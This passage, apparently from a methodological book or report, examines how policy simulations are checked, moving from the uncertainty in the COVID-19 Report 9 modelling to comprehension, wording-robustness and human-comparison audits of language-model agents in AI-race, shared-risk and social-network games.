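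The check for this fault is a list of every parameter and the disease its value came from. An outsider could not have compiled one from the program in March 2020, because the code was, in Ferguson's words, "all in my head, completely undocumented". *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* calls the lack of documentation defensible given the time pressure, and credits the report with stating many of its assumptions openly. There is also little sign that the values inherited from influenza distorted the death totals. When Edeling and colleagues later varied the inputs, those describing places and geography, including relative transmission in different types of place, had a comparatively small effect.

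### How the uncertainty got lost

*Report 9* projected 8,700 deaths in total under one version of suppression. In this version, schools close and everyone keeps their distance whenever weekly intensive-care admissions pass 60, and both measures stop when admissions fall below 15. To test how reliable such estimates were, Edeling and colleagues worked with the Imperial team to narrow CovidSim's 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19, to the 19 that mattered most. They gave each a plausible range instead of a single value and ran the simulation 3,000 times per scenario on a supercomputer.

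The average prediction came to almost double the published one, and the range included unlikely outcomes five or six times higher. To measure how much CovidSim magnified uncertainty, they divided the relative spread of the output by the relative spread of the inputs:

amplification = (σ/μ of the deaths) / (average σ/μ of the inputs)

where σ is the standard deviation and μ the mean. The inputs varied by 19.5 per cent of their mean on average and the deaths by 61 per cent, so CovidSim roughly tripled the uncertainty. In a scenario with looser triggers it doubled it. An official shown only the single prediction for that looser scenario would have expected 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With the same policy settings and reasonable doubt about the inputs, the simulation could reach that number in under 200.

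Even the wider ranges did not include the number of deaths Britain recorded. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, which suggests that the real one had started earlier than the team assumed. Small errors in the growth rate compound quickly, since cases that double every five days multiply 64-fold in 30 days, while cases that double every four days multiply about 181-fold. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March 2020 at between 3.7 and 4.2 days and said that *Report 9* had covered a range that included it. That is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't help readers who remember only a single figure from it.

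The simulation lacked a sensitivity analysis like the one by Edeling and colleagues, in which three inputs accounted for roughly half of the variance in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. Nobody could have measured two of those inputs, the effect of social distancing on contacts and the delay before sick people isolated, in Britain before the measures began. The analysis would not have given ministers the right answer, but it would have shown them how much depended on guesses about behaviour.

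Fitting a model to the death count would not have been a sufficient check either. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found several sets of assumptions that all produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but gave very different estimates of how many people had been infected or were immune. A government needs those two estimates to decide when to lift restrictions.

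Averages can hide uncertainty as much as single runs do. Edmonds and ní Aodha show this with an agent-based simulation of an invented fishery, in which many species evolve, compete and eat one another. They ran it 20 times at each level of fishing. The average catch was highest when boats took 50 fish per time step, so a conventional adviser would report that figure. But at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one of the 20 runs. Edmonds and ní Aodha do not claim that real seas behave like this. They propose using agent-based models to discover ways a policy could go wrong, because they doubt that such models can forecast what will happen. As of 2019, Edmonds knew of no agent-based model whose predictions had proved reliable.

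Governments had few procedures for catching such failures. *[In]Credible Models* cites a review of agent-based models used in policymaking since 2000, which found no mention of a public administration formally assessing a model's quality before using it. Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Transparency Imperative* that if a model has no documentation, its builders may be the only people able to justify decisions based on it, shifting responsibility from elected officials to the builders.

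### The part of *Report 9* that held up

The Imperial team's figure of 510,000 deaths was for a Britain that took no action. Britain did act, so comparing the figure with the actual death toll doesn't show that the simulation failed. Edeling and colleagues stress that the team never claimed to be forecasting deaths in the coming months. The team's main message was that several measures would have to be combined, and it also predicted that infections would rebound quickly if the measures were relaxed before a vaccine arrived.

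Events confirmed this. Britain relaxed its restrictions in the summer of 2020, infections rose again in the autumn, and further lockdowns followed that November and in January 2021. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives, but that they became inevitable only through the governments' own acts and omissions (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It therefore did not endorse lockdown as the only policy that could have worked. The team's timetable was wrong about vaccines, which it assumed were at least 12 to 18 months away. Vaccinations began in less than nine months.

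The simulation's policy conclusion held despite errors that made its death totals unreliable, because the margin was wide. Under the best of the milder packages, the need for intensive-care beds peaked at eight times the available capacity. Even if the simulation had overstated that peak fivefold, hospitals would still have run out of beds. The policies also ranked in the same order when the team varied how infectious and deadly the virus was.

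Anyone could also check the simulation's headline figure of 510,000 deaths with simple arithmetic. If 81 per cent of 65 million people catch the virus, as the team predicted, and 0.9 per cent of those infected die, there are about 474,000 deaths. The team's range for the death rate, 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, gives about 211,000 to 737,000 deaths. This range is wide, but inaction would have been unattractive even at the low end.

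The successful forecast that infections would rebound once controls ended is only limited evidence for the simulation. *Report 9* itself mentions that this happened in American cities in 1918, so a historian might have made the same forecast without a simulation. Nobody can test the prediction for a country that does nothing to control the epidemic.

Checking also takes time, and delay is harmful in an epidemic. Ferguson told the inquiry that his group published its first estimate of the death rate on 11 February 2020, but the government's modelling committee, which wanted comparable results from several independent groups, did not report one until after 1 March. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the inquiry's finding that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, though that number also comes from a model and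 no later event can confirm it.

### Which faults carry over to language-model agents

Using language-model agents would not prevent the cod assessors' mistake, because it came from the data. In the example of the ministry and its fines, incident reports have the same weakness as catch rates, because reports can fall while the incidents continue. A simulation calibrated to them would mislead the ministry whatever kind of agent it used. Averaging can also do harm, for instance if an analyst reports only the midpoint of two language models' conflicting estimates of compliance.

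Simulations with language-model agents are more likely to be used outside their intended purpose because they are easier to adapt. Turning an influenza simulation into a COVID-19 one took experts and new data, but turning a simulated drug regulator into a simulated AI regulator may take only a new persona. Their assumptions are also harder to check. A reviewer with enough time can ask where each of the COVID-19 simulation's 940 parameters came from, but a language model's assumptions about regulators are not written down anywhere.

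The loss of uncertainty is likely to get worse too, partly because repeated runs are expensive. At the June 2025 prices that Larooij and Törnberg give for a modest simulation, 3,000 runs would cost between $15,000 and $300,000 per scenario. A single run of a language-model simulation also produces a readable story with named characters and reasons, which is easier to remember than a probability distribution.

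Some of these problems were specific to the older technology. Undocumented code is less of an obstacle now that language models can read a program and describe it. The rigid behaviour of CovidSim's simulated people was also a limitation, since the Imperial team itself expected the public to change its habits without being told to. Language-model agents can read the simulated news and decide to stay at home. But because compliance in CovidSim was a number, Edeling and colleagues could vary it and see how much the results depended on it. When agents decide for themselves, there is no such number to vary, so researchers need another way to check whether the agents behave as people would.

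## Checking that the agents understand the rules: AI race games

Researchers have to check that agents understand their situation before asking whether the agents behave as people would. A simulated company that neglects safety may be responding to competition, or it may have lost track of who is ahead, and the log looks the same in both cases. Understanding is easier to check in a game with a few fixed rules, because every question about its rules, score and payoffs has a right answer.

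### The race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed such a game for human players. Two players each run a company in a technological race. In every round, both choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move advances the company by 1 step, an Unsafe move by 1.5. Each round also pays a small sum that depends on both choices:

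| Your move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe pays a company more and moves it faster, whatever its rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so players never know which round will be the last. The average length is nine rounds. The company that has gone furthest wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each.

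The cost of Unsafe development comes at the end, when the winner (or each tied company) faces a setback with probability

q = p_max × (Unsafe moves / rounds)

The maximum risk, p_max, is 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 and stays fixed throughout a race. A setback wipes out everything the company has earned, including the prize. A company that loses the race faces no setback and keeps its round payments.

In an example race of nine rounds, p_max is 0.60. Company A plays Unsafe six times, Company B plays Unsafe in four of those six rounds, and all other moves are Safe. A advances 12 steps and B advances 11, so A wins the prize of 100 on top of 15.8 in round payments. A's setback risk is q = 0.60 × 6/9 = 0.40, so its expected earnings are (1 − 0.40) × 115.8, or about 69.5. B keeps 12.2 for certain.

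A could have done better by playing Safe in one of the two rounds where only A played Unsafe. It would still have won by half a step, and the lower risk would have raised its expected earnings to about 76.3. If it had played Safe in both rounds, it would have tied, with expected earnings of only 46.2. To choose well, a player has to know the rules, track both companies' progress and risk, and work out how each move affects its expected earnings.

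### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. Participants had five attempts to pass a comprehension test, which was required before playing, and 27 failed. During the race, the screen showed each player's progress and accumulated risk, so players didn't have to add them up.

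The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 0.90 than at 0.60, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and 64 per cent of the time at 0.10.

The researchers then looked for other explanations. In one analysis, the odds of an Unsafe move were more than twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In another, which gave each pair of players its own baseline, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is even less certain. It appears mainly after rounds in which both players chose Safe, and it is significant only if the analysis also accounts for each player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han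 call these findings exploratory. They are the best human data available for this game, but they are an uncertain benchmark for language models.

### Testing the program, then the agent

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham and colleagues gave the same game to language models and added a version for three to five companies. They propose a four-level audit: mechanical validity, task validity, stability under equivalent descriptions, and comparison with human play. They argue that researchers should not call an agent's play strategic or human-like until it has passed the earlier levels.

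Mechanical validity means that the program applies the rules correctly, which is ordinary verification. For the race above, it must report 12 steps for A, 11 for B and a setback risk of 0.40. It must also collect every company's move before revealing any. If an agent's reply is unreadable, the program has to substitute a move, which affects every later round, so Pham and colleagues mark the whole race as contaminated.

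The next level, task validity, is evidence that an agent can recall the rules, track the state of the game and work out the payoffs. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested this in 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. It asked models about the rules, past moves and running totals in every round. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) used similar questions in a game about agreeing on names and found accuracy nearly always above 80 per cent.

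The race audit consisted of 41 questions, which produced 685 answers because the researchers repeated and reworded them. The examples in this table are invented to show what each type of question demands:

| Skill | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a one-round payoff | What do you earn if you play Unsafe and your rival plays Safe? | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | How many steps does an Unsafe move add? | 97.4% |
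| Scoring a finished race | Who wins, and what does each company keep? | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the state | After these four rounds, how far has each company got? | 37.0% |
| Updating the state | What will your risk be if you play Unsafe now? | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | What is a prize of 100 worth at this risk? | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rules but could not reliably apply them to a race in progress. Some of its errors were arithmetic, since its overall accuracy rose from 52.1 to 75.6 per cent when the question included a verified calculation.

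These scores are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. The study compares seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with human players, but the audit does not measure how well any of these models follows the race. They may well do far better, but they have not passed the test that the researchers set as a condition for interpreting an agent's play.

Poor state tracking is also the easiest weakness to work around. During the race, the prompt gives each agent the current state, much as the screen did for the human players, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct it. A program cannot supply a move's expected payoff as easily, because the payoff depends on what the rival will do and when the race ends.

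### Right answers, unchanged play

Newer models pass such tests, but passing guarantees less than one might hope. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models in a different game about shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units (20 per player if shared equally), everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys all savings with a known probability.

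All five models answered every question about the rules correctly, 3,600 answers in total. These questions were easy because the prompt contained the answers. A harder question was which of two outcomes leaves a player with more on average: giving 2 in every round and reaching the target, or giving nothing and missing it. The first leaves 20 for certain, while the second leaves an average of 36 if the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and 4 if it is 90 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent, Grok 4.20 46 per cent and Qwen3-235B 33 per cent.

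The three models that did well answered differently as the risk changed, but played almost the same way. Agents that had answered the questions contributed an average of 20.1 units at 10 per cent risk and 20.3 at 90 per cent.

Four of the five models contributed about as much as usual even when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect. Extreme caution might lead a player to prefer a guaranteed 20 units at low risk, but it can't explain contributing at zero risk. Part of the explanation is that the prompt didn't include the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. Both still contributed their full share of about 20 units at 10 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full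 share at high risk.

Besides asking comprehension questions, researchers therefore need to test how the agent plays when one move is plainly wrong, and count how often it makes that move. In the race game, setting the maximum risk to zero would make Safe the wrong move, since Unsafe development would then earn more, move faster and carry no risk. If an agent told to maximise its earnings still played Safe, it would probably be reacting to the word "unsafe".

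### The same game in other words

The third level of the audit tests for such reactions. An agent that responds to the game rather than its wording should act the same under two descriptions of the same game. Pham and colleagues ran two experiments on this with Qwen2.5-7B.

In one version, the agents received a card showing how each combination of moves would affect immediate payoff, progress and risk. They could have calculated everything on the card from the rules. Unsafe play rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent, though with 30 races per version the margins of error overlap. Average earnings did not improve. Only 3.3 per cent of first-round moves changed, so most of the difference built up later, as each changed move altered the situation the agents faced next.

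In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and described the game through eight different stories. Neither the choice of letter nor the story should affect how the agents play, but the story changed their play by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe and had no effect when Q meant Safe.

The researchers draw no firm conclusions from this, for two reasons. The assignment of letters alternated from one repetition to the next, so the effect of the letters can't be separated from differences between repetitions. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, with only 12.5 per cent of its state updates correct. Its moves are therefore best described as responses to a text, not as evidence of how it would handle a race that it understood.

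### Comparing agents with human players

For the fourth level, Pham and colleagues compared how 340 people and 420 model players, 60 for each of the seven newer models, played the first five rounds. People played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

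By this measure GPT-5.4-nano plays almost like a human, but it is hard to infer a strategy from an average. Suppose one company copies its rival's last move and another tosses a coin, and both end up playing Unsafe half the time. If a regulator persuades each company's rival to play Safe, only the first company will change its behaviour. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tests separately whether an agent's moves have the right overall frequencies and whether it follows the right conditional rule.

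To look beyond averages, the researchers used a clustering program that groups similar sequences of moves and positions and leaves unusual ones unassigned. It found eleven patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, while most of the models appeared in only a few. GPT-5-nano had 95 per cent of its sequences in three mostly safe patterns, and Claude Opus 5 had all of its sequences in two. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people on average, but 52 per cent of its sequences fit none of the patterns.

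Some of this contrast comes from the design. The 340 human players were different people who met different opponents, whereas each model played against a copy of itself. There were also more than five times as many people as players from any one model, and a larger sample is more likely to include every pattern. These differences don't explain why GPT-5-nano's play was so concentrated, but a fairer comparison would match the models against varied opponents.

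The researchers also measured which facts about the race best predicted a player's next move. For people, the best predictor was the rival's previous move, which carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight. It carried 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure but played Unsafe less than half as often as they did, so which model looks most human depends on the measure used.

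Even this measure can mislead. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's last move indicated the risk level. This is why Claude Opus 5 appears to respond strongly to its rival, with a weight of 43 per cent. Results from the races with three to five companies can mislead in a similar way. When GPT-5-nano's persona made it fond of risk, the companies in the lead played Unsafe more often than those at the back, 63 per cent against 50. Being in the lead may not have caused this difference, since Unsafe moves put companies in the lead.

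Risk-tolerance personas affected the models' play far more than risk tolerance affected people's. Before the race, the human players chose among six gambles ranging from safe to very risky, and their choice was almost unrelated to how they then played. When Pham and colleagues wrote the same six levels of risk tolerance into the models' personas, moving from the lowest to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. An analyst who gives a simulated chief executive a "risk-tolerant" persona therefore largely determines the result.

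### Evolutionary game theory as a benchmark

Researchers without human data often compare agents with theory instead. Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread through a population when players tend to copy others who earn more. In a common version, a player who earns f_B copies one who earns f_A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))

where β sets how strongly earnings matter. If β is 2, a player who earns one unit more has an 88 per cent chance of being copied. If β is 0, copying is a coin toss. Now and then a player also switches strategy at random.

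Fernández Domingos and Han applied this to four strategies for the race: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 0.10. The copier that opens with Unsafe is the most common at 0.60, and the copier that opens with Safe becomes the most common at 0.90.

At a maximum risk of 0.90, it is better to come second than to win. Suppose the copier that opens with Safe meets a company that always plays Unsafe in a nine-round race. The copier loses half a step in the first round, matches its rival from then on and finishes just behind, with 16.6 units and no risk of losing them. The winner has 118.4 units but a 90 per cent chance of losing them, so their expected value is 11.8.

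This table shows how often the theory expects Unsafe play and how often people and three of the models chose it:

| Unsafe moves | p_max = 0.10 | p_max = 0.60 | p_max = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary benchmark | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People (from round 2) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

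None of the four rows of observed play shows the sharp drop that the theory predicts between 0.60 and 0.90. This does not mean the models are irrational, because the benchmark describes a population that has copied and discarded strategies for a long time, whereas a language model's choices in the race come from its training and the prompt. The model plays a copy of itself, starts each race afresh and gets no information about which strategies earned more elsewhere.

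People don't follow the benchmark either. Fernández Domingos and Han got their theory close to the human results only by allowing more random switching and lowering β to 0.01. At that value, someone who earns ten units more has a 52.5 per cent chance of being copied, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected at random. A theory this noisy will tend to predict middling rates of Unsafe play, so its agreement with the human results is weak evidence that copying explains what people did.

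The theory applies more directly to language models if each model is treated as a strategy. Huynh and colleagues did this for their shared-risk game by measuring what each model earned in mixed groups, then calculating which models would spread if players copied the better earners. In a population of six, which forms a single group, the model that contributed least did best. At 90 per cent risk, such groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In a population of 30, a model that paid exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. This approach could help forecast which AI agents firms would keep using if they simply replaced the worse earners, but not how human decision-makers behave.

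### Simulated users, developers and regulators

In the simulation by Buscemi and colleagues, language models play a user, a developer and a regulator. The simulation relies on the evolutionary benchmark alone. Basing trust on the regulator's reputation had very different effects with GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and these effects are easier to judge once one knows what the regulator stands to earn.

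The regulator receives 4 if the user adopts the AI system. It loses either 0.5 or 5 for being strict, depending on the version, and another 0.5 for punishing a developer, but punishing also brings a reward. Suppose first that users ignore reputation and adopt the system anyway. When being strict loses the regulator 0.5, a lenient regulator earns 4, while a strict one earns 3.5 if the developer complies and 3 plus the reward if it does not. The strict regulator earns more only if the developer does not comply and the reward is above 1. When being strict loses it 5, the reward would have to be above 5.5.

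If users trust only a strict regulator, a lenient one earns nothing. With a compliant developer, a strict regulator earns 3.5 at the low cost and loses 1 at the high cost. Reputation should therefore encourage strict regulation much more at the low cost than at the high cost.

Neither model followed this logic in single-round games. Reputation led to more trust with GPT-4o and to low trust with Mistral Large, however much strictness reduced the regulator's payoff. Each model therefore matched the theory in one case but not the other, as would happen if it had a fixed tendency and responded little to that reduction. Asking the regulator agent what it would earn by being strict would have shown whether it could calculate its payoff, but Buscemi and colleagues report no comprehension test.

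In games of ten rounds, the GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out largely compliant and became less so, while trust among those playing users stayed low. With Mistral Large, trust and compliance dipped and then recovered. Giving one of the agents a personality, such as that of a risk-taking user or a strict regulator, made the two models behave more alike. In most of these games, users withheld trust, developers broke the rules and regulators were lenient.

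Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the agents' departures from theory may reflect real attitudes to AI in their training data. They also accept that the departures may simply be bias, and call their explanations hypotheses. Without data on real users, developers or regulators, the study cannot show which explanation is right. It has validated only a partial match between two language models and a theory. Its advice to regulators, to keep the cost of regulation manageable and get better at catching offenders, is sensible, but most of it already follows from the payoff table.

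### What passing the checks would show about real AI companies

Suppose a future model passes all four levels. It answers every question about the race correctly, plays the same way regardless of what the moves are called, and matches the human players in averages, patterns and responses to rivals. An analyst could then say that the agents' Unsafe moves are responses to the race rather than to a misreading of its rules. An analyst would need to establish at least this before claiming that competition makes simulated companies cut corners.

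The claim would still apply only to this simulated race. Real companies have no rulebook that states the maximum risk, and much of the dispute over AI safety is about how large the risk is. In the game, a setback hurts only the company that caused it, whereas a real failure can harm people who had no say. The players cannot talk to each other, no regulator intervenes, and a typical race ends in nine rounds.

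The human players also don't represent AI executives. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 per cent came from South Africa. The prize of 100 was worth £2. They decided alone and within two minutes, while a company takes months and involves its board, lawyers and investors. If a model matches these players, that is evidence only about how people recruited online play a short game.

Real executives also miscalculate, so an agent that always calculates perfectly could be a poor stand-in for a company. But this excuses a failed comprehension check only if the agent's errors resemble those that executives make. Qwen2.5-7B failed to update a running total after one move, a mistake that a company with a finance department is unlikely to make.

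A government might want to know whether stricter liability for accidents would slow a race between AI companies. In the game, the nearest equivalent is raising the maximum risk from 0.60 to 0.90. The evolutionary benchmark predicts that Unsafe development would almost disappear. Gemini 3 Flash chooses it 18 percentage points less often, while GPT-5-nano, like the human players, hardly reacts. Better comprehension scores would not show which of these results applies to real companies. The government would need evidence about real firms for that, as the ministry did before doubling its fines.

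## Checking that results survive changes of wording, model and design

An agent that understands the rules perfectly can still change how it plays when a researcher describes them differently. A simulated race between companies may therefore result more from the layout of the prompt than from competition. Researchers test for this by changing one choice at a time and checking whether the conclusion holds.

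A change of representation alters only the description of the simulated world given to the model. Examples include rewriting a prose persona as a list and renaming the moves, as was done in the race game. A change of design alters the simulated world itself, for example by changing how much agents remember, who can see whom, or who moves first.

### One persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change on older models from four families: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. One experiment was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, run 30 times per condition. Players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

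Researchers gave each agent a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and stay competitive. They wrote the persona as two sentences of prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose version, about 97 per cent with the table and 23.0 per cent with the list. The difference between prose and list was 75.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3).

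The wording of the three versions differs slightly. The list ends with a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, because the table contains the same instruction. The switch from prose to list also lowered cooperation by 77.7 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.7 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1.3 in DeepSeek. Other changes had less effect on GPT-5.2. Describing the moves in moral terms raised cooperation by 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt presented past rounds shifted it by 6.2 at most.

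### How interaction enlarges or shrinks an effect

The effect of a change is the average outcome after it minus the average outcome before it. Its size, S, is the same number without the sign. To find out what interaction does to S, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that moves at random and one that copies the agent's last move. They averaged the four sizes and calculated the interaction gap:

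A = S(LLM against LLM) − S(LLM against fixed opponents)

A positive A means that the change matters more when language models play each other. These are the results for the switch from prose to list, with cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | S, fixed opponents | S, LLM against LLM | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 |
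| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 |

For GPT-5.2, the effect grew from 27 points to 75, so A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481. For DeepSeek, it shrank from 10 points to about 1.

Interaction can enlarge an effect. Suppose agents in a ten-round game never forgive a defection, and a format makes them defect unprovoked once, in round 2. Against an opponent that always cooperates, an agent then cooperates in nine rounds instead of ten, so S is 0.1. Two such agents playing each other both defect in round 2 and in every later round. Only the first round is cooperative, so S is 0.9 and A is 0.8. Interaction can also hide an effect. If a format changes only how agents respond to defection, the change does not show up in a game between two agents that never defect first.

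The same model can show both patterns. Changing the persona from prose to a table shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 0.589 against fixed opponents but only 0.012 against a copy of itself, for an A of about −0.58. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports that agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with prose against the opponent that always cooperates. That is possible only if the agents with the table defected every time and the agents with prose never did.

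Some of the gap may simply come from differences in the prompts. In the games against fixed opponents, the prompt describes the opponent as following an unknown fixed policy. In the other games, it describes the opponent as another model with the same kind of prompt, which is a reason to cooperate from the start. A therefore combines the effects of interaction and of this information. A gap in the first round cannot come from interaction, because neither player has seen a move yet.

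Interaction is one way a full simulation can go wrong even if each part passes its own tests. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Bias Cascade* with a two-round game. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random in round 1, then try to match in round 2, where the first player repeats their choice. If the second player cannot see that choice and repeats their own, they match half the time. If the second player can see it, a human who copies it always matches, and a model that does the opposite never matches. With either response, each player still chooses 1 half the time, so the players' individual records look the same even though disclosure helps the humans and harms the models.

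### A debate about AI regulation

The second experiment by Ye and colleagues simulated a social network where 100 agents discussed for 15 rounds whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. Each agent had a fixed opinion, saw recent posts from its neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers presented the agents' personas either as bullet points or as prose.

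GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action in both versions 99.7 per cent of the time, but chose the same person to respond to only 55.1 per cent of the time. Two runs with the same format would also differ somewhat. The effect on the whole network is clearer. Its measure is assortativity, which is 0 if agents respond to each other regardless of opinion and 1 if they respond only to their own side. The table shows the change from bullets to prose:

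| Model | Responses to other opinion groups (percentage points) | Assortativity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +5.15 | −0.194 (−0.220 to −0.167) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.93 | −0.002 (−0.015 to 0.010) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.31 | −0.035 (−0.050 to −0.019) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −7.35 | −0.023 (−0.068 to 0.022) |

Prose made GPT-5.2 agents respond to the other side more often and DeepSeek agents less often. The change was statistically significant in all four models, but the increases and decreases nearly cancel out, so the average change of −0.2 points makes the format appear to hardly matter.

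Changes to the design had more consistent effects. When agents were active in half of the rounds instead of 30 per cent, assortativity rose in all four models, by 0.068 to 0.108. Extending their memory from two rounds to four raised assortativity in every model except GPT-5.2. Showing them ten posts instead of five changed it by 0.015 at most.

### The TRAILS list and the audit card

Ye and colleagues organise such changes into a list called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It has five kinds of change to representation and eight to design. The examples here apply it to the ministry that wants to double its fines:

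| Level | What to vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Format | Company personas as prose or as a list |
| | Order of instructions | Reporting duty before or after the profit goal |
| | Wording | "Fine" or "penalty" |
| | Form of the history | Past fines as a table or as a narrative |
| | Sequence of interactions | Which company's report the regulator reads first |
| Design: agents | Model | GPT, Claude or DeepSeek |
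| | Traits and goals | Cautious or aggressive companies |
| | Beliefs and reasoning | How companies revise their estimate of being caught |
| | Memory | Three months or twelve |
| Design: interaction | Protocol | Whether companies can talk to each other |
| | Intervention | Fines at once or after a year |
| Design: environment | Structure | One regulator or several |
| | Population | Five companies or fifty |

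Nobody can test everything on this list, so Ye and colleagues match the audit to the type of claim. An exploratory claim, such as "companies might hide incidents", needs evidence that the result does not come from a single prompt, random seed or model. A mechanism claim, such as "companies hide incidents because fines are high", must also hold when researchers change the agents, their memory, the interaction rules, the environment or the way they measure the outcome. A policy claim, such as "doubling the fine will reduce injuries", needs the widest and most precise audit, because officials may take it for a forecast. This order is sensible, but Ye and colleagues do not say how many models or runs each level requires.

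Their audit card turns this into five steps. The researcher states the claim, lists the changes to test and says which correspond to something real. Before seeing any results, she fixes the alternatives, the number of runs and the criterion for deciding whether the claim survives. She reports the size of each effect and gives one of four verdicts. A claim is robust if it survives every change tested, and scope-limited if it holds only under some realistic conditions. It is implementation-sensitive if an irrelevant choice overturns it, and inconclusive if there is too little evidence.

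With GPT-5.2, whether agents cooperated stably depended on how the simulation was implemented. The test of whether the social network produces echo chambers was inconclusive, partly because the researchers had not specified how much clustering counts as an echo chamber.

Statistical significance cannot replace such a criterion. Suppose an analyst had decided in advance that a change of up to 0.06 in assortativity would not matter. In the social network, GPT-5.2 fails, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passes because its whole interval lies within that limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash also passes, although its change is statistically significant. DeepSeek's change is not significant, but its interval extends to −0.068, so the result is inconclusive.

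### Designing an affordable audit

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to start from a hypothesis, run the smallest comparison that could refute it, and use the result to choose the next comparison.

The ministry's hypothesis is about the effect of the fine, so the ministry should test each choice at both levels of the fine. Suppose that doubling the fine cuts injuries from 40 to 28 a year with prose personas and from 60 to 48 with list personas. The format changes the number of injuries by 20, but doubling the fine prevents 12 in either format, so the hypothesis survives. It would fail if injuries instead rose from 60 to 61 with list personas.

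Two levels of the fine, three models and two formats make 12 combinations. With ten runs each, the audit takes 120 runs, which would cost between $600 and $12,000 at the June 2025 prices that Larooij and Törnberg give for a modest simulation. For each pair of runs, one at each level of the fine, the ministry can choose other settings, such as memory length and turn order, at random and use the same settings in both runs.

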